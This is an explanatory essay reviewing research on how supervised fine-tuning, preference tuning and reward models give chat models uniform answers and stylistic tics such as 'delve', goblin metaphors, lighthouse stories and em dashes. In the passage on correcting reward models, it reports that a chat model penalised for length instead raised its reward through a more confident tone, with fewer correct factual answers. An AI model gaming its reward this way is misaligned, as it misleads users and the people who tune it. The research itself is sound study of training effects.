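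On three social surveys, three of the four small chat models tested were too uniform, with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, both Gemma models were too uniform but both Qwen models were too varied. Further SFT on human answers moved the ratios towards 1, the human level, from either side. With more than about 3,000 survey answers, every model's typical ratio was within 10 per cent of that level, although one model got worse with very small sets before improving with larger ones. Multiple-choice answers and program structure differ greatly from prose style, but the result fits the arithmetic of SFT, which pulls a model towards the variety of its examples, whether wide or narrow.

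Models from different companies also give similar answers, which is a separate problem. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and found average similarities of 71 to 82 per cent between the answers of different models. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when describing phone cases. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data or training on other models' output as possible causes, but could not check either for commercial models.

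Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that an embedding model will give any two answers to the same request a high similarity score. They found that 20 to 32 per cent of pairs that expressed different ideas still passed the original study's threshold of 0.8. The original study's pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains, but without a human comparison nobody can tell how much of it is specific to models.

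*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) tracked how similar two open model families, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, were during training. Many differences in the form of their text became pronounced during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), while preference tuning continued to bring their answers closer in meaning and vocabulary. If this pattern holds for other models, a chatbot's individual style comes more from its example answers than from preference tuning, which does more to make different chatbots' answers alike in content.

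## How slight preferences among raters become strong habits

Supervised fine-tuning reproduces a habit about as often as it appears in the example answers. But preference tuning can put a phrasing in most of the model's answers even if it wins only slightly more than half of its comparisons.

### From a narrow vote to a common word

A reward model gives every answer a score, $r$. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, set out the usual link between scores and votes, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry proposed in 1952:

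$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r(A) - r(B)) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a score gap of 1 gives 73 per cent. Conversely, if raters prefer $A$ with probability $p$, the gap is $\log(p/(1-p))$.

RLHF then adjusts the chat model $\pi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

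The first term is the average reward of the model's answers. The second is the penalty for straying from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability and grows as they move apart. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. For a request $x$ and an answer $y$, the best possible model under this objective is

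$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this formula for $r$ and put the result into the objective, which becomes $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$ for each request. The first part doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

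Suppose that raters compare answers that differ only in whether they contain the word "vibrant", and choose the one with the word 52 times out of 100. The reward gap is log(52/48), or 0.08. Training multiplies the odds of the word by $e^{0.08/\beta}$:

| $\beta$ | Odds multiplied by | Share of answers with the word, starting from 5% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 5.4% | 52% |
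| 0.1 | 2.2 | 10.5% | 69% |
| 0.02 | 55 | 74% | 98% |

If a model used the word 50 per cent of the time at the start, training with $\beta$ at 1 would make it match the raters' split. With $\beta$ at 0.02, the model would use the word almost every time, even though nearly half the votes went against the word.

The effects of separate features multiply. At a $\beta$ of 0.1, an answer with two features that each win 52 to 48 becomes about five times as likely as before training, relative to an answer with neither. Register consists of many small features, so it can change a lot even if raters only slightly prefer each one. A feature can also win 52 to 48 when few raters care about it. If 4 per cent of raters always choose the answer with the feature and the rest choose at random, it wins 4 + 48 = 52 per cent of the time.

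The calculation assumes that the reward model has learned the gap exactly, that the gap is the same for every request, and that training reaches the optimum. A real run stops after a limited number of steps and may fall well short of that optimum. The effect of $\beta$ also depends on the scale of the rewards. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by that constant. They used a $\beta$ of 0.02 in a real training run, so the last row of the table is plausible, but the factor of 55 holds only if the rewards keep the scale of the Bradley–Terry formula.

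Training may amplify some preferences that raters don't have. If a dataset has 1,000 pairs in which only one answer contains a given word, and raters don't care about the word, the answers containing it will still win at least 52 per cent of the pairs by chance about one time in ten. A reward model that learned such a pattern would pass it on to the chat model, which may be how some models acquire quirks that others lack.

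DPO has the same optimum. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains the step that makes the reward model unnecessary: solving the formula for $\pi^*$ gives the reward as $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that is the same for both answers and so cancels. For a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, DPO therefore minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

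Over many similar pairs that split 52 to 48, this loss leads to the multipliers in the table. But for a single pair with one verdict, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the answers grows, because it doesn't record that the verdict was close. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, left open how the over-optimisation known from RLHF would appear in DPO.

### A taste for the familiar

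Raters may share a preference that affects almost every comparison. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have met often and to judge text that is easy to process as more truthful. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that raters therefore favour conventional text, which they call typicality bias. They model it as a bonus for answers that the reference model already considers probable:

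$$r = u + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$$

Here $u$ is how good the answer really is and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

$$\pi^* \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta}\; e^{u/\beta}$$

Among equally good answers, only the power changes their relative probabilities. If $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the power is 6, and a 60/40 split between two phrasings becomes 0.6⁶ to 0.4⁶, or about 92/8. Requests for jokes, poems and stories have many equally good answers, so the model would often give the most familiar one.

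To estimate $\alpha$, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers that had equal correctness ratings and responded to the same request, and tested whether people rated the answer that a base model gave more probability as more helpful. The estimate was 0.57 with the base version of Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with that of GLM 4.5. In four other preference datasets, the preferred answer was the more probable one roughly 54 to 62 per cent of the time. One of the four, UltraFeedback, contains ratings by GPT-4, so it provides little evidence about people's preferences.

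These estimates are better evidence that the bias exists than that it produces a power of 6. The formula uses the log probability of the whole answer, but Zhang and colleagues fitted $\alpha$ to the average per token. For a 200-token answer, 0.57 on the per-token scale is about 0.003 on the whole-answer scale. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the power would then be 1.03, and the 60/40 split would barely change. For a ten-token joke, the power would be 1.57 and the split about 65/35. The estimate may also partly reflect real differences in quality, since the clearer of two equally correct answers may also be the more probable.

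Typicality bias explains the sameness of chat models' answers better than it explains their register. Zhang and colleagues measured typicality with base models, which use most constructions at near-human rates. A preference for text to which these models assign high probability would therefore favour ordinary phrasing. It could make a model tell the same joke every time, but it doesn't obviously explain why GPT-4o uses participial clauses at five times the human rate. Explaining that habit requires either example answers that already had it or raters with a more specific preference.

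### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that changes only the prompt. In verbalized sampling, the user asks the model for several responses, say five, and the probability of each. The researchers reason that a model asked for one joke gives a stock joke because that is the most typical response, but when it is asked for a distribution of jokes, the most typical response is a varied set.

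In creative writing, the new prompting method made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as direct requests did. When asked directly for a story beginning "Without a goodbye", a model kept writing about a partner who had vanished. With the new prompt, it wrote stories about an email from an old friend, the last star going out, and a DJ who collapses mid-song.

Asking for several answers may matter more than asking for probabilities. Human judges scored how different pairs of jokes were on a scale from 1 to 4. Direct requests scored 1.83, a plain request for five jokes scored 2.93, and verbalized sampling, which also asks for probabilities, scored 3.01. Verbalized sampling had a clearer advantage for poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that it had no consistent benefit over asking for all the answers to a question. With up to 100 answers per question, GPT-4o covered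 93 per cent of the possibilities with the plain request and 87 per cent when also asked for probabilities. A small Llama model covered 92 per cent with the plain request and 94 per cent with probabilities.

Zhang and colleagues also tested models from successive stages of training, which helps show how much raters' preferences contribute to the loss of variety. When the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 was asked directly for poems, their variety fell from 45.4 per cent in the base model to 20.8 after SFT and 10.8 after DPO. About 70 per cent of the loss came before this model had trained on any preferences. Verbalized sampling kept the figure at around 30 per cent throughout post-training.

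Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found a similar build-up in a simpler task. They asked models to draw repeatedly from a stated distribution, such as 70 per cent A and 30 per cent B, and scored the mismatch between the draws and the distribution from 0 to 1. For OLMo 2, the mismatch was 0.24 in the base model, 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It also rose from 0.20 to 0.45 between the base and tuned versions of a Mistral model whose developers describe no RLHF stage. Preference tuning can evidently strengthen a model's tendency to settle on one answer, but that tendency can also develop without it.

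Verbalized sampling uses extra tokens, and weaker models sometimes write worse under it. It also seems to improve variety more than register. When Zhang and colleagues used it to simulate people whom a charity volunteer was trying to persuade to donate, the simulated donations were closer to those of real participants, but the replies were still harder to read than human ones.

### Long answers, lists and bold type

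Researchers have long known that reward models respond to layout, which is easier to measure than familiarity. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) covers biases towards length, multiple paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold type, and measures each with a simple count, such as the number of characters or double asterisks, which mark bold text. *BiasReducer* (2026) also lists emoji.

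The same tastes can distort rankings of chat models. On Chatbot Arena, visitors ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. If voters like long, heavily formatted answers, a developer can climb the ranking by changing the layout alone. In 2024 the site's operators introduced an adjustment that adds style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(s_A - s_B + \sum_k w_k d_k\Big)$$

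Here $s$ is a model's strength, and each $d_k$ is the difference between the two answers in length or in the number of headings, lists or bold passages. The weights $w_k$, estimated from the votes, account for whatever these features can explain. Lamparth and colleagues note that controlling for length changes the order of models in crowdsourced rankings. But if a model writes longer answers because it explains more, the adjustment can overcorrect by attributing some of the explanation's value to length.

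Counts alone can't show that a reward model favours lists, because answers with lists may be better in other ways. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, then rewrite the results without that feature, so that both versions had been rewritten. They gave the pairs to four reward models and also asked GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to judge them directly. For each feature, three people also judged each of 100 pairs.

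Models chose the version with a list 89.5 per cent of the time and the wordier version 60.1 per cent of the time. The reward models mostly agreed with the human majority on lists, but disagreed with it in more than half the cases on both jargon and vagueness. The jargon was fairly extreme. One rewritten answer said that exercise "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis", and people who reject that might still prefer a modest amount of technical language.

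The reward models' training data may explain part of this. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer had a list, that answer was labelled as preferred 65.5 per cent of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4 per cent, which by the formula above is enough to multiply the odds of jargon by about six when $\beta$ is 0.1. But the reward models had also exaggerated the pattern. The five features in the rewritten pairs had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and 0.36 with a reward model's choices. Amplification can therefore begin when the reward model learns from the votes, before the chat model has trained on any rewards.

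### Newer reward models and the cost of correcting them

Reward models can now be biased either for or against length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems. For each problem, they compared an incorrect solution of about 184 words with a correct one of about 171 words, and then with a padded version of the correct one that averaged 477 words. An older reward model based on DeBERTa favoured the padded solutions. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, chose the correct solution less often when it was padded.

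Some of the corrections work. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained reward models on extra pairs in which the losing answer had the unwanted feature. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length, and it rose slightly for lists. Fein and colleagues found the direction in a reward model's internal activity that separates long answers from short ones, and removed it before the model computed its score. This reduced the length bias without making the reward model less accurate.

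Correcting the reward can still change the chat model in unexpected ways. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a newer reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every 100 tokens. The answers became shorter, as intended. They also became more confident in tone, and the model got fewer open-ended factual questions right, neither of which happened without the penalty. The researchers suggest that the features raters seem to like tend to occur together, so when training can no longer increase the reward through one, it does so through another. They reviewed 30 published methods for removing such biases and found that none reported enough evidence to rule this out. The usual check scores a fixed set of answers, so it misses a new habit that appears only in the answers the retrained chat model writes.

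### When the rater is a model

Many of these ratings come from AI models rather than people. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that as of 2026 many new projects use feedback from AI models or ready-made reward models instead of human ratings, partly because little open human data exists. GPT-4 supplied the ratings for UltraFeedback and Nectar, two common preference datasets. According to *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), GPT-4 tends to prefer its own answers and those of models trained to respond like it.

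Fein and colleagues found a related bias in reward models, which scored an answer higher or lower depending on how closely it resembled the writing of particular language models. Their method for removing length bias did not remove this one, which seems to involve many features at once. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested three commercial models as judges and found that they disagreed with people most on length and vagueness.

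A style can therefore spread through ratings as well as through example answers. The formula amplifies slight preferences whether the rater is a person or a model, so if GPT-4 favours prose like its own by even a few points, a model tuned on its ratings will move towards that prose.

### Predicting what a preference dataset will teach

If training amplifies small differences between chosen and rejected answers, a developer should be able to find those differences before training. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Anatomy of Post-Training* with Dolci, the open dataset used for Olmo 3. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci's example answers, then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features that each tend to respond to something recognisable, such as bold type or religious text.

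Their dataset-wide method clusters features that tend to be active together and sorts the preference pairs into groups by what either answer contains, regardless of which was chosen. Within each group, it measures how much more often a cluster appears in chosen answers than in rejected ones, then compares that difference with the one in the rest of the dataset. The comparison matters because chosen answers might be longer across the whole dataset and so contain more of almost every feature. The method keeps only differences that go in the same direction in both halves of the data.

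Bhalla and colleagues then ran DPO and compared the model's answers before and after. The predictions accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in how much the feature clusters changed (an R² of 0.9). A second method, which looks for lessons tied to particular kinds of request, such as speculative physics questions, had an R² of 0.58. Many of these kinds of request made up only about 0.1 per cent of the data, too little to change the model much. The test requests came from Dolci itself, so the methods might predict less well for requests unlike those in the training data.

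The dataset-wide method picked up formatting and a typical assistant tone as things that DPO would teach. To see whether a developer could prevent this, Bhalla and colleagues tried to hold back one feature at a time: bold type, emoji, horizontal rules, tables or em dashes. The two most successful approaches were token filtering and reward shaping. Token filtering leaves the tokens that a classifier associates with the feature out of the training. Reward shaping subtracts a score for the feature from the reward:

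$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, s(x,y)$$

In the invented "vibrant" example, subtracting 0.08 from the reward of every answer containing the word would exactly cancel the raters' preference. In the real experiment, both approaches reversed most of the increase in formatting between SFT and DPO, generally with little loss of accuracy on standard tests. The results varied a good deal with the classifier.

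Suppressing one feature usually suppressed the others too. For instance, a simple classifier trained to detect bold type seems to have learned to detect heavy formatting in general. This overlap helps a developer who wants plainer answers overall, but not one who wants to remove emoji and keep tables. Classifiers built from the sparse autoencoder were more selective but removed less formatting.

The experiment gives unusually direct evidence about one stage of training. In this recipe, DPO made all five kinds of formatting more common than they were after SFT. The preference pairs caused the increase, since changing how the model learned from them largely removed it. But the target was the rate after SFT rather than the human rate, so any habit learned from the example answers would remain.

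Grammar may also be harder to correct than layout. In a separate test, Bhalla and colleagues planted traits in 5 per cent of the fine-tuning examples and 5 per cent of the preference pairs. One was a tendency to mention goblins, and the trained model did so in half of its answers to a set of standard test questions. Token filtering was less reliable for broad traits such as formality, which have no particular words to filter out, but reward shaping still reduced them.

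### Do readers want these answers?

A developer could argue that lists and bold type win votes because they help people, and the evidence partly supports this for lists. People in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study preferred lists nearly as often as the reward models did, and they had to explain each choice in writing, so this wasn't just a reflex. Arena voters choose between answers to their own questions, and presumably know what they wanted.

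The reply is much weaker for jargon and vagueness, where the human majority often rejected the version that reward models preferred. But participants made these judgements quickly, in studies meant to take three or four minutes each, and they were judging answers to other people's questions. Someone who has to act on an answer may discover only later that it was too vague to use. Arena users also normally vote soon after reading, so their votes can miss the same problem. Better votes would need to come from people who had tried to use the answers.

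A rater who prefers a list to a paragraph in one comparison doesn't necessarily want a list in every answer. In the reward models' training data, the answer without a list still won 34.5 per cent of the time, perhaps because the question called for an explanation or the rater preferred prose. Even with better votes, training with a small $\beta$ will give lists to nearly everyone unless the reward model learns to recognise such cases.

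## Stock words, punctuation and story elements traced to their sources

Example answers can pass a habit from one model to the next, and ratings can turn a slight preference for a phrase into frequent use of it. Either could explain almost any verbal tic, so tracing a particular one takes more specific evidence. The most convincing test would be to remove the suspected source, retrain the model and see whether the tic disappears. That is expensive, and outsiders can't do it for commercial models, so most researchers compare how often a word appears in different sets of texts and use the differences to argue for a likely source.

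### "Delve"

In 2023 and 2024, readers of scientific papers noticed a sudden increase in words such as "delve" and "intricate". Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, looked for such words in 26.7 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of mostly biomedical research. They picked the 50 words whose use had grown most between 2020 and 2024, leaving out words such as "omicron" whose growth had an obvious explanation. They also had ChatGPT-3.5 summarise 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write new abstracts from the summaries. ChatGPT's abstracts used 21 of the 50 words significantly more often than the originals did.

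The simplest explanation would be that these words were common in ChatGPT's training text. OpenAI has not published that text, so Juzek and Ward checked collections that probably resemble parts of it. These are the rates per million words for five of the 21:

| Word | PubMed | arXiv abstracts | News and transcripts | Wikipedia | ChatGPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| delves | 0.3 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 183 | 23 |
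| intricate | 6.2 | 17.9 | 4.8 | 2.1 | 163 | 316 |
| underscores | 4.9 | 5.0 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 60 | 1,049 |
| surpasses | 1.0 | 11.2 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| boasts | 0.2 | 0.4 | 14.1 | 1.5 | 5.4 | 0.6 |

Training text could account for "surpasses" and "boasts", which are more common in one of the human collections than in ChatGPT's abstracts, but it doesn't explain the first three words well. The last two columns are further evidence against it. They show that between two OpenAI models, "delves" fell to an eighth of its earlier rate while "underscores" rose seventeenfold, and the models' web text is unlikely to have differed that much.

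Juzek and Ward gave the human abstracts and ChatGPT's versions to the base and chat versions of Llama 2 to look for an effect of later training. They measured entropy, which is high when a model gives similar probabilities to many possible next words. The base model averaged 1.62 on the human abstracts and 1.63 on ChatGPT's, while the chat model averaged 1.05 and 0.89. Chat training had evidently made Llama 2's predictions more certain on ChatGPT's prose than on human prose. But nothing links this difference to the 21 words in particular, and the Llama 3 chat model scored almost the same on both kinds of text (1.17).

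In a more direct test, Juzek and Ward first had 201 people in India choose between abstracts with and without the stock words, and found no overall preference. Participants tended to reject abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because they already associated the word with ChatGPT.

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tried again with a better design. They had the base and chat versions of a small Llama 3.2 model complete 9,853 half-finished abstracts, and scored each word by how much more the chat version used it. "Nuanced" had the largest increase, from 0.6 to 51 uses per million words. They then had the chat model write hundreds of abstracts from each of 50 sets of keywords, discarded any that contained "delve" or other notorious words, and selected 30 pairs of abstracts of similar length, one with a high total score and the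 other with a low one.

AI companies often hire raters in the Global South, so Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people there, 90 per cent of them in Africa. They excluded 46.8 per cent, mostly for failing attention checks. Participants preferred the high-scoring abstract in 52.4 per cent of the remaining 4,039 choices.

Preference tuning can turn a margin that narrow into a strong habit, but the margin may not be real. The main significance test treats every choice as independent, although each person made up to 20. A second analysis allows for differences between people and between pairs, but it tests whether the preference differs from zero rather than from the 50 per cent of an even split. The standard error in that analysis is about 1.6 percentage points, which puts 52.4 per cent one and a half standard errors above an even split. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about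 one time in eight.

When the high-scoring abstract contained "nuanced", participants chose that abstract only 46.6 per cent of the time, compared with 54.5 per cent in the other pairs. These raters apparently disliked the word whose use training had increased most. It may have become notorious, as "delve" had, in which case people recruited today can't show what raters preferred a few years ago.

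Even a firm preference for these words would not rule out the example answers used in SFT as a source of the overuse. Llama's chat version had been through both SFT and DPO, but Juzek and Ward set SFT aside because nobody had shown that it causes overuse of words. That is a weak reason, since SFT reproduces whatever habits its examples contain. They mention the OLMo models as a good option for later work, and OLMo's separate checkpoints after SFT and DPO would let researchers separate the effects of the two.

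A popular theory is that people in countries such as Nigeria use "delve" more in formal writing, and that raters there passed it on to the models. The journalist Alex Hern proposed a version of this in the Guardian in 2024, arguing that cheap outsourced labour in Africa was shaping AI English. Juzek and Ward searched the International Corpus of English and found no variety in which the 21 words were especially common. But the corpus has only about a million words for most varieties, so a word that occurs once per million could easily be missing by chance, and the search can't rule the theory out.

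The 2025 study also doesn't establish whether African English is responsible, because it had no comparison group from Britain or the United States. Juzek and Ward suggest that raters who skim unfamiliar text may treat certain words as a sign of quality. Hurried raters anywhere could do that, so even a strong preference for those words among African raters wouldn't show that African English was the cause.

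### Goblins

*Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how OpenAI's models began to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors, a habit the company could investigate using its own training records. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent and that of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The increase was larger and easier to trace with GPT-5.4.

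The "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose in ChatGPT, produced 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of mentions of "goblin". That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. The Nerdy system prompt asked for playful language, which explains part of the difference.

To find the rest, OpenAI compared answers the model had written to the same task during reinforcement learning, with and without creatures. A reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than those without either word in 76.2 per cent of the datasets.

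This reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, but mentions increased by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. The same parameters produce both kinds of answer, so training on one can easily change the other.

The habit could then also spread through example answers. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the SFT data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Developers often reuse answers from reinforcement learning as SFT examples, so the next model can learn a rewarded word by imitating them. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did without that personality.

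OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered them out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training, so the company added an instruction against goblins to the prompt of Codex, its coding tool.

The evidence that the reward caused the habit is strong, because OpenAI examined the reward and tracked the habit during training. But the 76.2 per cent figure shows how widely the reward favoured creatures, not how strongly. Answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and the reward may have favoured them for that. Scoring pairs of answers that differed only in whether they mentioned a creature would have settled this. OpenAI's account also doesn't explain why the model's playful answers contained goblins before any reward favoured them.

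### Lighthouse keepers

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) used simple requests such as "Tell me a story" to collect 5,000 stories each from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. At least one of 11 words (three names, seven jobs and "lighthouse") appeared in 88.3 per cent of the 20,000 stories. About half the stories had a lighthouse, and a quarter had a character called Elias. Claude gave 56 per cent of its stories the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

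The researchers looked for these words in 2,700 contemporary books and in the public training data of OLMo 3. The table gives rates per million words.

| Word | Models' stories | Published books | Fiction in web text | Fiction in post-training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Mara | 5,200 | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

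The post-training data comes closest, but the gap is still very large. Only 3,053 of its 78,958 stories contain any of the 11 words, and many of the others are fan fiction about games, cartoons and Japanese media. If OLMo used the words as often as these examples do, they would appear in about 4 per cent of its stories.

A word's overall frequency in the training stories is a poor guide to how often a model will use it, partly because many of those stories answer detailed requests, while Hamilton and Mimno's prompts gave no details. Suppose 2,000 of the 78,958 training requests were just as bare, and half of the answers to them mentioned an Elias or a lighthouse. That would be only 1,000 stories, about 1 per cent of the total, but a model that imitated its examples perfectly would use those words in half of its answers to "Tell me a story". Hamilton and Mimno did not report a separate rate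 for bare requests, but they found that the lighthouse stories were concentrated among generic fiction, which fits this explanation.

The second is that training can make a rare habit common, as it did with the goblins that Bhalla and colleagues planted in a small share of their training data. The lighthouse words also become more common with each stage of OLMo's post-training data. They appear in 3.0 per cent of the stories in the SFT data, 8.0 per cent in the DPO data and 10.9 per cent in the reinforcement learning data.

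Hamilton and Mimno counted only the chosen answers, so the rise at the DPO stage does not establish that preferences are responsible. If the chosen and rejected versions of a story both feature Elias, the pair does little to train the model to use the name more. Counting the rejected stories would be easy, since the data is public.

Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, describe this work as an end-to-end attribution of the pattern to its source documents. Hamilton and Mimno only speculate about the cause. They suggest that models may learn to avoid adult content and copyrighted characters, which are common in the training stories, and fall back on the safest material left. That could explain why the stories are so tame, but it does little to explain why so many of them include a lighthouse.

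The words may also have come from other models, which wrote many of OLMo 3's example answers. If those models already wrote about Elara, OLMo could have learned to do so from them. OLMo's data would then show how the habit spread but not how it began.

### The em dash

*The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) links chat models' use of the em dash to markdown, a system of plain-text symbols for headings, lists and bold type. Much of the well-organised text on the web uses markdown, in which hyphens mark list items and divide sections. Freeburg theorises that models learn from such text to use dashes as boundaries between ideas, and that post-training then strengthens or weakens the tendency. When a user asks for plain prose, the headings and lists disappear, but the em dash can stay because it is also ordinary punctuation.

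To test this, Freeburg had twelve models write essays on ten everyday topics, with and without an instruction to use flowing prose and no markdown. Eight published essays provided a human baseline. These are some of the rates per 1,000 words:

| Writer | No instruction on format | Told to avoid markdown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.6 | 9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.1 | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 7.0 | 5.4 |
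| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Human essays | 3.2 | |

The human essays ranged from 0.3 to 17.1 em dashes per 1,000 words, so even GPT-4.1 used them no more than some people do. In a further test, GPT-4.1 still produced 3.9 per 1,000 words when explicitly told not to use them.

GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek fit the theory, since their dashes mostly survived an instruction that removed all other formatting. Claude and Gemini fit it less well, since their dashes almost vanished too, although the instruction did not mention dashes. Freeburg attributes such differences to post-training, which the theory allows to raise the dash rate, lower it or leave it alone. The theory is therefore compatible with any result, which Freeburg acknowledges makes it hard to test.

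The comparison between base and chat models is even weaker. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B wrote four em dashes in 8,186 words, and the chat version wrote none. Four dashes are too few to support much of a conclusion. Their rate, 0.5 per 1,000 words, is also well below the human average, so the base model showed no overuse for later training to amplify.

Nobody has tested the first step of the theory, that dashes in training text mostly mark structural boundaries. Freeburg suggests counting them in a large corpus. The same corpus could also help test a rival theory from the software engineer Sean Goedecke, who attributes the habit to digitised books from the nineteenth century, when em dashes were most popular. Freeburg also considers a third possibility, that raters think em dashes look educated.

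In the Olmo 3 preference data, Bhalla and colleagues found that DPO increased em dashes, among other features, and that suppressing one kind of formatting usually suppressed the others. Em dashes and markdown therefore seem to be linked in what a model learns from preferences. This provides some of the missing evidence for the second half of Freeburg's theory, but it doesn't show that the link began in web text.

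### "Not X, but Y"

Many readers now see sentences such as "This is not a course. It is a journey" as a sign of machine writing. In *Artificial Epanorthosis*, Boggia (2026) calls this pattern epanorthosis, the classical rhetorical figure of correcting oneself, often to say something stronger. Boggia attributes it to promotional web text and, above all, to raters who like confident phrasing.

The measurements can't confirm either cause. Boggia compared three sizes of Claude with human texts in seven genres. The models used the figure more than people did in speeches (33.5 times per 10,000 words, against 14.9) but less in informal answers to questions (1.3, against 8.2). The other five genres showed no significant difference, and Boggia notes that neither of these two differences would remain significant after correcting for seven tests. Boggia didn't include a base model or count the figure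 in promotional web pages. Juzek and Ward's findings about single words were inconclusive, and Boggia calls the link to raters "inferential" because it extends those findings to a whole construction.

*Not X, but When*, the study of the Mandarin version of the phrase, comes closer to testing the cause. It first assesses whether each use was needed. "The problem isn't the processor, but the disk" helps a user who has just replaced the processor, but its first half is unnecessary if nobody has mentioned the processor. Of 307 uses by commercial models, 52.8 per cent were correct but unnecessary, compared with a third of the 33 human uses.

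The researchers then edited the models' answers and gave both versions to five reward models. Where the contrast was unnecessary, three clearly preferred "not X, but Y" to "Y, not X", choosing it in 68 to 77 per cent of the comparisons that were not ties. A fourth had a weaker preference for it, and the fifth preferred the other order. In a second test, the edit removed X. Among pairs with equal scores for general quality, the five reward models chose the original in 53 to 69 per cent of cases, though its greater length may have helped it.

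Claude Sonnet 5.5, acting as a judge, also preferred the original to the version without X, giving it an average score of 0.63, where 0.5 is a tie. The score was the same whether or not the contrast was needed, so training on scores from a judge like this would teach a model to use the phrase more often, but not when to use it.

The evidence from training is less clear. In the open models, the phrase generally became more common after SFT and again after DPO, but the increases were tiny. OLMo 2's increase at SFT became a decrease when the researchers left out answers that had been cut off. In OLMo 2's 376,910 preference pairs, the phrase appeared in 253 chosen answers and 200 rejected ones. This difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for the length of the answers and how much Chinese they contained. A phrase found in fewer than one answer in a thousand is also unlikely to have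 taught the model much directly. Similar phrases in English could have had an effect, but the study did not count them.

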